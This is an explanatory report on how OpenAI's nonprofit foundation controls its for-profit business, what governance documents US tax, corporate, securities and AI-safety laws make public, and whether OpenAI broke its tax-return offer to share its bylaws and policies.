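# AI companies controlled by nonprofit boards: what they promise to disclose, what they publish and who holds them to it

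## How a nonprofit comes to control an AI company

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The nonprofit, which took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group. Both have the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a related arrangement in which a trust elects most of the board. At both companies, investors provide the money, but people whose job is to put the mission first choose all or most of the directors. Whether outsiders can rely on this arrangement depends on what the boards have promised to disclose and who can act if they don't disclose it.

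### The legal building blocks

A nonprofit is a corporation without owners. It can make large profits but may not pay them out to anyone, and it must serve the purpose in its founding documents. In US law, a charity is a nonprofit whose purpose earns it an exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. OpenAI's founders chose that form in 2015. US law also has a separate category of "private foundation" with stricter rules, but the OpenAI Foundation, despite its present name, still qualifies as a public charity, according to Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, a paper from the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles.

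Like other corporations, a nonprofit has a board of directors, who choose the chief executive and make the biggest decisions. Directors have a fiduciary duty to act with loyalty and care, putting the organisation and its purpose ahead of their own interests. In an ordinary company, stockholders can sue directors who neglect that duty. A charity has no stockholders, and the people it exists to help may be too numerous or scattered to enforce the duty themselves, so state law gives that role to the attorney general, the state's chief law officer. In Delaware, where OpenAI's founders incorporated it, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For OpenAI these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

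A charity may control a business as a subsidiary. The subsidiary can sell shares to investors and pay its engineers partly in stock, but the charity can do neither. This difference explains most of OpenAI's legal history.

The subsidiary may also be a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with stockholders. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit that the company has named. The law does not rank the three, so directors have considerable discretion.

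### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began as a research laboratory with no products or revenue. Its founders thought progress would come mainly from top researchers' ideas and less from giant computers, so a charity funded by donations seemed workable. OpenAI (2024) reports receiving $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, plus computing credits and discounts. Amazon provided $1.8 million of these credits and discounts, and Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud each provided at least $50 million.

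OpenAI's founders had underestimated how much computing power they would need. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 from two years earlier. The company wrote this letter to defend its record to California's attorney general after a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders had asked the state to step in. According to the letter, the board saw by 2018 that rising computing costs threatened the mission. A year later, OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion.

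In March 2019 the board created OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit, and capped what investors and employees could earn from it. The cap was 100 times the original investment, according to *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* from Transformer, a publication that covers AI. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The company also warned investors that its duty to the mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit. It first raised more than $100 million, then $1 billion from Microsoft.

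On paper, the charity controlled the business, had a claim on all profits above the cap, and reserved the right to govern AGI if OpenAI ever built it. Its board used its power most visibly in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI told California that many investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because it could not offer them traditional equity. Those who did invest made their money conditional on OpenAI changing its structure soon.

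On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed changing much more than the cap. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and it would run and control the whole business. The nonprofit would hold some of those shares and hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI wrote that it needed to raise more capital, and that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at the scale now required. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. People who valued the 2019 design saw that restriction as its purpose.

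*OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (The Decoder, 2024) reports that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, saw "red flags". He worried that a rich nonprofit on the side would give the business licence to become a "normal company". Others objected because the charity already held control of the company and a claim on the largest profits, both for the public's benefit. A fair price in shares might replace the profits. It is harder to see what could replace the control, since the charity's purpose was to see that AGI turned out well, and money for hospitals and schools does not do that.

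Attorneys general oversee charities, so if the charity had lost control of the business, they would have lost oversight of it too. Only stockholders could then have acted if the company grossly disregarded its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that opposed the plan, makes this argument. It seems the strongest one against the December proposal, partly because it does not depend on anyone at OpenAI having bad intentions.

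Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, when news of a conversion first came out. She hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to what it had heard from civic leaders and to "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general's offices. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that dialogue as "prompting".

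OpenAI still removed its profit caps. In a letter to employees, Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong companies.

OpenAI needed capital, but later events suggest that it didn't have to end nonprofit control to raise it. The company got its ordinary stock, the nonprofit kept its power over the board, and the valuation kept rising, reaching about $500 billion in October 2025. It was $852 billion when OpenAI disclosed in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, according to CBS News, in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Investors were evidently willing to pay for a company controlled by a nonprofit, though they might have paid more for one that wasn't.

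### What the charity kept and what it gave up

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, after Delaware issued a statement of no objection and California concluded a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. These two documents, the 2025 agreements, are the source of most of OpenAI's written obligations to the public. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions. Under those that Delaware announced, the nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the business's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

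The campaign set this outcome beside the two earlier designs. Its comparison, shortened, runs as follows.

| | Structure of 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Control at the level of management | A minority stockholder's powers | Appoints directors and can remove them; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
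| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion, or some 9–19% | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers in the first row |

Not For Private Gain still calls the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but also a substantial improvement on the first proposal. Both judgments are fair. The charity recovered a lot compared with the December plan, but it lost the general precedence over profit that it had under the 2019 structure. It also lost the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The new agreement gives Microsoft access to the models through 2032, including any human-level system.

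It is harder to settle whether the charity got a fair price. Its old claim would have become enormously valuable if OpenAI grew so profitable that investors hit their caps. Its new stake rises and falls in proportion with everyone else's. How the two compare depends on how likely one thinks that extreme outcome is. According to Transformer, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company.

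OpenAI gave the nonprofit a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This restores some of the nonprofit's claim on the gains if OpenAI is extremely successful. Outsiders can't tell how much, because OpenAI has published neither the number of shares involved nor the details of the caps it abolished. Not For Private Gain also points out that a tenfold target gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better.

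### Who owns the company and who controls it

According to OpenAI's *Our structure* page, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Microsoft appoints no directors, although its stake was slightly larger than the nonprofit's.

The OpenAI Foundation can control OpenAI Group with a 26% stake because a company can issue shares with different voting rights. The stake entitles the Foundation to 26% of the value of the stockholders' interest, while its power to appoint directors comes from Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. Microsoft's influence comes from contracts. It reportedly receives about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on its cloud services.

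Percentages like these shrink whenever a company sells new shares, which is called dilution. OpenAI disclosed at the time of the restructuring that Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5% without the recent funding rounds. If OpenAI Group now sold new shares amounting to 10% of the company after the sale, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 23.4%.

There is little sign that the Foundation's stake was diluted in the first months. Microsoft still reported a stake of about 27% as of 31 March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), and new shares would normally have reduced both stakes. The public has dollar figures for the Foundation's holdings but no updated percentage. Its 2025 tax return, which The New York Times obtained, valued its equity at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. It had about $14 million at the start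 of that year. The Times article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), appeared in December 2026 and still relied on the 26% that OpenAI had announced fourteen months earlier. A stock-market listing that sold new shares would lower that percentage, but it would not by itself remove the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N stock, not the size of its stake.

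People use "OpenAI" for both the nonprofit Foundation and the for-profit Group, which causes a good deal of confusion. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote as chair of the board that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit", meaning the Foundation. Transformer opened its account of the same event by calling OpenAI a for-profit company, meaning the Group.

The Foundation and the Group each have their own board. The Foundation's directors owe their loyalty to the mission, while the Group's must balance the mission against other interests, except on safety and security matters. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, reviews safety practice across both organisations and can stop a model's release. Jennings and Bonta monitor them from outside and have promised to continue.

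The two boards have almost the same members. When the restructuring closed, every director of the Foundation also sat on the Group's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. Kolter attends the Group's meetings as a non-voting observer. The 2025 agreements gave OpenAI one year to have two directors who serve only the Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that by January 2026 other charities were openly questioning the Foundation's independence.

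## Which governance documents exist and which the law makes public

Outsiders cannot easily settle other charities' doubts about the Foundation's independence, because much of the evidence is in documents that few people have read. A governing document sets out who makes decisions in an organisation and by what rules. Strictly speaking, a corporation's governing documents are the certificate of incorporation, which creates it, and the bylaws, which regulate its board. At a company like OpenAI, a good deal of power also depends on resolutions that set up committees, agreements among stockholders, and contracts between the charity and its business.

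No single law makes all of these documents public. Tax law lets the public check on organisations that pay no income tax, corporate law puts a company's basic governing document on record, and securities law protects people who buy shares. California and New York have recently added laws about the safety of powerful AI models. None of these laws was written to show who controls an AI company, so what the public can read depends partly on which ones happen to apply.

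### What each document settles

A certificate of incorporation sets out the corporation's purpose and, if it has stockholders, their classes of shares and voting rights. OpenAI's first certificate, from 2015, is online in a copy of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's charity registry. The certificate irrevocably dedicates OpenAI's property to charitable purposes and requires any assets remaining if OpenAI dissolves to go to another nonprofit or to the government.

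OpenAI Group's certificate, from October 2025, is more elaborate, at 30 pages, and authorises more than 23 billion shares, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, from a firm that sets up Delaware companies. Under a rule that Not For Private Gain found in the certificate, stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The California agreement doesn't mention this rule.

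Bylaws cover the number of directors, how they gain and lose their seats, and how many must attend for a vote to count. OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 made the directors the corporation's only members. Members had the exclusive right to elect directors, to remove them with or without cause, and to amend the bylaws. In other words, the board chose itself and wrote its own rules. (Under the certificate, oddly, the corporation had no members at all, but the practical result was much the same.)

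A conflict-of-interest policy sets out which outside interests directors must declare and when they must stay out of a vote. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws don't contain one, and only require directors to follow any policy that exists. They allow contracts with a director's own company if the disinterested directors know the facts and approve in good faith, or if the contract is fair to OpenAI.

A committee's mandate is the resolution or charter that gives it part of the board's authority. Under the 2016 bylaws, a committee could use most of the board's powers, but only "to the extent provided in the resolution", so an outsider can't tell what the committee may do without reading the resolution.

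Stockholder and voting agreements commit owners to vote a certain way or give someone the right to nominate a director. Contracts between a nonprofit and its subsidiary can matter as much as anything in the certificate of incorporation, since they may give a safety committee a veto or set how many staff the nonprofit can borrow.

The table below adds the filings and reports in which outsiders most often find these rules, or learn how a company applies them.

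| Document | What it settles or reports | Who has a legal right to see it | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Purpose, share classes, voting rights | Anyone | Delaware's Division of Corporations, for a fee |
| Bylaws | Board size, elections, removal, committees | Directors, members and stockholders; anyone, if they form part of a public filing | Form 1023, California's charity registry or a stock-market filing |
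| Form 1023 | The case for tax exemption, with supporting papers | Anyone | The charity or the tax authority |
| Form 990 | Yearly finances, directors, pay, related companies | Anyone, for three years | The charity, the tax authority or free online databases |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | What directors must declare and when they may not vote | Nobody outside, unless it forms part of a public filing | Form 1023, if the applicant attached it |
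| A charity's audited accounts | Income, assets and debts, checked by an outside accountant | Anyone, if California's rule applies | The charity |
| Committee mandate | What a committee may decide | Nobody outside, except for some committees of listed companies | The company, if it agrees |
| Stockholder and voting agreements | How owners vote and whom they may nominate | The parties; anyone, once a listed company has filed them | Stock-market filings |
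| Contracts between nonprofit and subsidiary | Staff, information, approval rights | The parties; anyone, once a listed company has filed them | Stock-market filings |
| Delaware benefit statement | Progress on the company's public benefit | Stockholders, at least every two years | The company |
| Frontier AI framework | How a developer manages catastrophic risk | Anyone | The developer's website |

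### Charities' tax returns and accounts

Any member of the public can ask a charity for its application for tax exemption, Form 1023, and its yearly returns, Form 990. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explains the rules in its guide *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. A charity must make each return available for three years from its due date or filing date, whichever is later. The application has no time limit, and the charity must include the supporting papers and the IRS's letters about it. A charity must answer a written request for copies within 30 days, unless it has already posted the documents online. The fine for not complying is $20 a day, which is negligible for an organisation with billions of dollars.

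Applicants must attach their founding document and any bylaws they have adopted to Form 1023, so anyone can read a charity's original rules. Later versions are harder to get. A charity reports significant changes to its governing documents in Part VI of Form 990, but it describes them in its own words and normally doesn't attach the new text.

Outsiders have still learned a lot from these returns. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission stated in its return for 2024. The next return showed that the Foundation awarded about $41 million to over 200 organisations in 2025, according to a New York Times report that Slashdot quoted.

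These disclosures come late, however. The return for 2024 came out in November 2025, so on the same schedule a change that the Foundation made in January 2026 might not appear until November 2027. Donors' names may never appear, because the Foundation is a public charity and, unlike a private foundation, does not have to disclose them. The duty to disclose also applies only to the charity, so OpenAI Group has no public return of its own. Neither does Anthropic, as Willison (2026) points out, because it is not a nonprofit.

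On line 19 of Part VI of Form 990, a charity must state whether the public could see its financial statements, its governing documents and its conflict-of-interest policy that year, and if so, how. A charity can comply by answering that it made none of them available. OpenAI gave a more generous answer in its returns for years, but it refused a request for such documents in 2023–24. The line lists the three items separately, so a charity that offers to share its "governing documents" hasn't necessarily offered its conflict-of-interest policy or financial statements.

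California goes further by requiring a charity that does business or holds assets in the state to register with the attorney general and supply its founding documents and current bylaws. The public can inspect the registry's records. The 2016 bylaws described above come from OpenAI's August 2017 registration.

Section 12586 of California's Government Code also requires a charity with gross revenue of $2 million or more in a year to have an independent accountant audit its financial statements. The charity must make the audited statements public within nine months of the end of the year, on the same terms as Form 990. In 2025 the Foundation gave away roughly three times what it had at the start of the year, so its revenue almost certainly reached $2 million. If so, anyone could have asked for its audited 2025 accounts from the end of September 2026, two months before the Times reported on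 its tax return.

### What Delaware makes public

Delaware sells copies of any corporation's certificate without requiring the company's permission. According to Willison, Zach Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's certificates from the state and shared them in an online folder. They show that Anthropic rewrote its stated public benefit after 2021. It first promised to develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and later for humanity's "long term benefit". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, cites copies of Anthropic's certificates in a Google Drive folder.

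Delaware doesn't collect bylaws. Stockholders can inspect a company's bylaws and other records if they have a proper purpose, and members of a nonprofit corporation have a similar right. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws made the directors the only members, so only the directors, who already had the records, held this right.

Under section 366 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation must also give its stockholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years. The statement must include the objectives and standards of progress that the board has chosen, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The company has to publish the statement only if its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require that.

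Delaware does not require public benefit corporations to issue public annual reports, but other states typically do, as Akin Gump's law firm note *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* explains. Press accounts sometimes get Delaware's rule wrong. Ebrahim, for instance, writes that a public benefit corporation must issue an annual report to its shareholders and the public.

The 2025 agreements require OpenAI Group to report to the public every year. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires "fully public reports" that demonstrate progress toward the mission, and leaves almost everything else about them to the company. Delaware's statute is much more specific about what a report must contain, but gives only stockholders the right to read it. A public report that met both sets of requirements would be more useful than either.

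### What a stock-market listing would force out

Securities law is by far the most demanding of these regimes. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing includes the company's certificate of incorporation, bylaws, audited accounts, important contracts and agreements that define stockholders' rights. The company must also name anyone who owns more than 5% of its voting shares, identify the directors it considers independent, and disclose any of its dealings above $120,000 in which a director or major stockholder has a material interest.

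These duties continue after the listing, and a company generally has four business days to report that a director has resigned or that it has amended its bylaws. Companies may black out parts of a contract that are immaterial and that they treat as confidential.

Anthropic has already been through this process, while OpenAI only started it when it submitted a confidential draft in June 2026. A company can keep its draft confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

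A stock market listing would probably make more of OpenAI Group's documents public than the OpenAI Foundation's, because only the Group would register its shares. Contracts between the two would probably count as important contracts with a major stockholder, so they might become public. The safety committee's mandate is a resolution of the Foundation's board, and no securities rule clearly covers it, so it could stay private even after a listing.

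### What the AI safety laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and which internal governance practices ensure that they follow their own procedures. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security.

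New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a similar framework and makes large developers register with the state. Both laws cover how a company handles dangerous models. A good framework could show which team tests a model and who approves its release. Neither law makes the company publish its bylaws, its committees' mandates or its contracts with a parent charity.

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, as Not For Private Gain (2026) notes in its review of OpenAI's first ten months under the new structure. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use this provision against OpenAI. It argued that the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated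 California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

Penalties for broken promises can also encourage a company to promise less. OpenAI already had a safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one. The older policy commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while under the newer one the company "may solicit and obtain input". The newer policy also largely excludes models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the older one covers. OpenAI may simply have written a document as narrow as the law required, but the legal penalty is now tied to the weaker of its two public descriptions of how it makes safety decisions.

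### What a stranger can obtain about OpenAI

As of December 2026, a persistent stranger with a small budget for copying fees could put together a respectable file:

- the certificates of the Foundation and OpenAI Group, with any amendments, from Delaware
- the Foundation's 2016 application for tax exemption and the letter granting it
- the bylaws of January 2016
- the Foundation's last three tax returns, and its audited accounts for any year in which California's rule applied
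- the 2025 agreements with California and Delaware
- the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, and the two safety frameworks, from the company's website.

The bylaws in this file are out of date. They allow at most seven directors, but the Foundation had 11 by October 2026, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the California agreement. The board must have changed the bylaws at least once, and a newer version may be in California's registry, depending on what OpenAI has filed there since 2017.

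The California agreement is the best guide to what remains closed, because it refers to several documents that the public can't read. One is the written consent that gives the Safety and Security Committee its authority, which the nonprofit's board signed on 15 September 2024. The agreement quotes only one phrase from it, about overseeing safety and security processes for model development and deployment. In November 2025 and again in September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release the full text.

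A separate contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, this right must be consistent with the practice before the restructuring, but OpenAI hasn't publicly described that practice either. The company had to send the contract to the attorney general promptly. An outsider could request that copy under California's public-records law, but the law exempts the attorney general's investigation files, and it is unclear whether those include a contract supplied in this way.

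The Support and Services Agreement is also not public. It obliges OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, without charge, the staff, services and access to research and models that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. A well-staffed safety committee could make extensive use of this right, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business.

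The same review found that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy or confirmed who sits on the Group's audit, compensation and nominating committees. The number of shares in the Foundation's warrant is also not public.

The missing definition of a "safety and security" decision may be the most important gap. OpenAI Group's directors must put the mission ahead of profit only in those decisions, so the definition determines how much of the business the rule covers. For example, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, and outsiders don't know whether the safety committee reviewed it or whether OpenAI thinks the committee has the authority to review such contracts.

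### What the documents can't show

If OpenAI published all of these papers, readers would know which decisions belong to the Foundation's board and which to the Group's. But nine people sit on both boards, and only the minutes might show in which role they had acted and for whose benefit. The 2016 bylaws required that minutes be taken at every board committee meeting and kept with the corporation's records. No disclosure law gives the general public access to those records, and a stock-market listing wouldn't change that.

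The agreements require a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, but they let the board itself decide whether a director's outside interests could compromise their judgment. Publishing the full conflict-of-interest policy would not reveal how the board applied it to, for example, a director who runs a large customer, or who argued for the decision.

The documents can also show that a power exists but not whether anyone uses it. The public learned how the Safety and Security Committee had used its power over model releases when its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. No disclosure law required OpenAI to reveal any of this.

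## OpenAI's statement that anyone could see its governing documents

For years, OpenAI told the US tax authority, the IRS, that its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest policy were available to the public on request, which was more than the law required. It said this on line 19 of its Form 990 tax returns. In December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, WIRED magazine asked for these documents, and OpenAI refused most of the request. Some news outlets called this a broken pledge. OpenAI has a better defence than that description suggests, but part of that defence is inconsistent with its own tax returns.

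### What OpenAI wrote on line 19

Charities answer line 19 in Schedule O, a supplement to the return. In OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ* for 2018, the whole answer is "Documents available upon request." OpenAI gave the same answer for 2020 and 2021, and again in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022.

Some reports quote a longer version. According to DailyAI, OpenAI had stated that the public could review copies of its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. That is a fair reading, but the names of the documents come from the IRS's question, and OpenAI wrote only the four words in reply.

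The table shows these answers, and the two that followed, beside the nonprofit's revenue in the same years. The revenue figures come from *Openai Inc*, a page in the free database of charities' tax returns run by ProPublica, a news organisation.

| Tax year | OpenAI's answer on line 19 | Nonprofit's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "Documents available upon request." | $49,968,631 |
| 2020 | The same | $3,481,784 |
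| 2021 | The same | $11,728 |
| 2022 | The same | $44,485 |
| 2023 | "No documents available to the public except as required by law." | $5,363,248 |
| 2024 | The same as for 2023 | $691,271 |

OpenAI signed the return for 2023, the first with the new wording, on 13 November 2024, almost ten months after WIRED's article. The same accounting firm prepared the returns for 2022 and 2024, so a new accountant probably doesn't explain the change.

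Altman signed the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, and its answer on line 19 is the latest in ProPublica's database. The New York Times has since obtained the return for 2025. Anyone can now ask the Foundation for a copy of that return and check whether the answer has changed again.

Under the exception "except as required by law", outsiders can still ask for documents the nonprofit must disclose by law. In 2023, for instance, its revenue passed the $2 million threshold at which California requires a nonprofit to make its audited accounts public.

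### WIRED's request and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told WIRED that the policy had changed. He indicated that since 2022 OpenAI had followed the industry standard of not distributing internal documents, according to Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024). WIRED received a limited financial statement that left out most of OpenAI's operations, according to the summary in Best of AI's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise To Disclose Key Documents To the Public* (2024). OpenAI withheld the governing documents and the conflict-of-interest policy.

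A statement covering only the nonprofit would fit that description. In 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, the nonprofit had two employees and spent about $1.3 million. Nearly all of its $44,485 in revenue was investment income. The larger sums went through the subsidiaries, and the nonprofit reported no share of their income.

OpenAI could therefore argue that it had honoured this part of the offer, because line 19 concerns the charity's own financial statements. That is correct, but in the same return OpenAI listed ChatGPT, the image generator DALL·E 2 and the speech-recognition system Whisper among the charity's accomplishments, explaining that the charity had achieved them through its control of the business. It is awkward to credit the charity with these products while leaving the business that made them out of the accounts.

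WIRED later found that two other nonprofits linked to Altman, OpenResearch and UBI Charitable, had also written for years that the public could review their documents on request, then withheld information about their finances and governance. OpenResearch studies the effects of giving people monthly cash payments, and UBI Charitable received $10 million from OpenAI in 2020. WIRED could not establish whether anyone had taken up OpenAI's offer or the other two in those years, according to an excerpt of its article posted by LeadingAge Ohio, an association of care providers. The offers may have been stock wording that nobody expected to have to honour.

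### Whether OpenAI broke a promise

OpenAI broke a promise if it said its governing documents were available, the public was entitled to rely on that statement, and OpenAI refused access when someone asked.

OpenAI made the statement in its Form 990. An officer signs the form under penalty of perjury, declaring that the return and its schedules are true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge. For 2022, OpenAI also reported that its board had reviewed and approved the full return.

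It is less certain that the statement was a promise. OpenAI was answering a question, printed in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, about whether the charity made its documents available "during the tax year". On a strict reading, the answer describes a past practice and doesn't commit the charity to anything. OpenAI was also free to change its practice as long as it reported the change.

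The best reply to the charge is that "available upon request" referred only to the tax year the return covered, but that reading makes OpenAI's answer rather strange. A charity completes its return after the tax year has ended, so the offer would have expired before anyone could read it. Most readers would take those words as an ongoing offer, and OpenAI could easily have written something narrower, as it later did.

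The spokesperson's reply creates a bigger difficulty. If line 19 reports what OpenAI did in a given year, the return for 2022 should have reflected a policy change made that year. OpenAI still gave the old answer in that return, which it can't have completed before 2023. The return for 2021 is easier to defend because it described the year before the change, although OpenAI submitted it on 15 November 2022, according to the electronic filing record of one of its schedules, OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022).

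If the policy changed late in 2022, OpenAI might say that its answer was true for most of the year, but the answer still left out a change that OpenAI knew about and that the question covered. It is therefore hard for OpenAI to treat line 19 as a report on past practice, date the new policy to 2022 and still call the 2022 return complete.

Carelessness could explain this without any intent to mislead. Much of OpenAI's Schedule O stayed the same from year to year, including the description of how it set executives' pay, so someone may have copied the old answer. But OpenAI did update the schedule for 2022, adding a note that it would adopt a whistleblower policy "as part of an overall governance update".

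Felix's appeal to industry standards depends on which industry he meant. DailyAI agrees that making such documents open is unusual, which is surely true of privately held technology companies. But charities, rather than technology companies, fill in line 19, in return for paying no income tax, and at least two other charities had made the same offer. In any case, what other organisations do can't settle whether OpenAI should have done what it said it would.

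The premise about reliance is the weakest if reliance is meant in the legal sense. A court would probably want evidence that someone acted on the statement, for example by donating, and lost something as a result. No such person has come forward. Donations to the nonprofit had also nearly stopped by 2022, falling from $49.9 million in 2018 to $1,611, according to ProPublica.

People can rely on an offer without using it, though. A researcher who believes the bylaws are available on request has no reason to collect them in a year without controversy, and a journalist has no story to write about secrecy. OpenAI could have a reputation for openness without having to produce the documents until someone asked for them.

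The refusal is the least doubtful part of the case, but it was only partial. OpenAI provided one of the three items in a limited form, and the public could still get the charity's original bylaws through the tax and charity authorities.

Calling this a "broken promise" is defensible in everyday speech but claims too much as a legal matter. More exactly, OpenAI withdrew a standing offer without announcing it, then repeated the offer in a tax return after the date it gives for the withdrawal. Repeating the offer is harder to excuse than refusing to share the documents, because a charity may reasonably keep its internal papers private but shouldn't tell the tax authority and the public that they are available.

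### Why the withheld papers mattered in December 2023

The 2016 bylaws, which outsiders could already get, were out of date well before the board dismissed Altman. They capped the board at seven directors, but OpenAI had nine at the end of 2022. Anyone using them to understand the dismissal was therefore relying on some rules that no longer applied.

The current bylaws would have shown how many directors had to agree to remove a chief executive or another director, and who could fill the empty seats. This mattered because three directors left between February and May 2023, which reduced the board from nine to six, so a simple majority needed only four people. OpenAI's return for 2023, signed a year after the crisis, lists when people joined and left, including the November departures, but does not give the votes or the reasons.

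The conflict-of-interest policy would have shown when a director with outside interests had to stay out of such a decision. Full accounts of the business would have shown how heavily it depended on investors, whose interests the board was free to put second to the mission. With these documents, even outsiders who disagreed with the decision could have judged whether the directors followed their own rules.

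The refusal also made the new board's later actions harder to follow. The board could amend its own bylaws after the crisis, and outsiders cannot compare the old and new versions unless both are public.

The tax returns provide only a little of the missing information. In the return for 2023, OpenAI confirmed that the directors still chose the board and approved changes to its rules, and added that they also approve "certain material transactions". The return for 2022 had no such explanation. OpenAI also stopped offering to show its rules in the 2023 return.

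Those descriptions can contain very little detail. In its return for 2024, OpenAI reported that it had made significant changes to its governing documents since its previous filing. The only change it described was that OpenAI Inc. had changed its name to OpenAI Foundation on 28 October 2025. The restructuring closed that day, and Altman signed the return less than three weeks later.

### What has come out since, and how

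Some of the newly reported papers were never secret, such as the nonprofit's 2016 application for tax exemption. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* used it to describe the organisation's early plans. In the application, OpenAI told the IRS that it would pursue its goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also listed a $10 million loan from Altman, one of its four founding directors, among its assets. The 2016 application can't show what rules the board was following in 2023.

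The attorneys general's review made more recent material public, chiefly the California agreement, which also shows that officials saw much more than the public did. The California Attorney General (2025) based his position on documents and information from OpenAI and its advisers, and made it conditional on their accuracy. Only someone who has seen those documents can check their accuracy.

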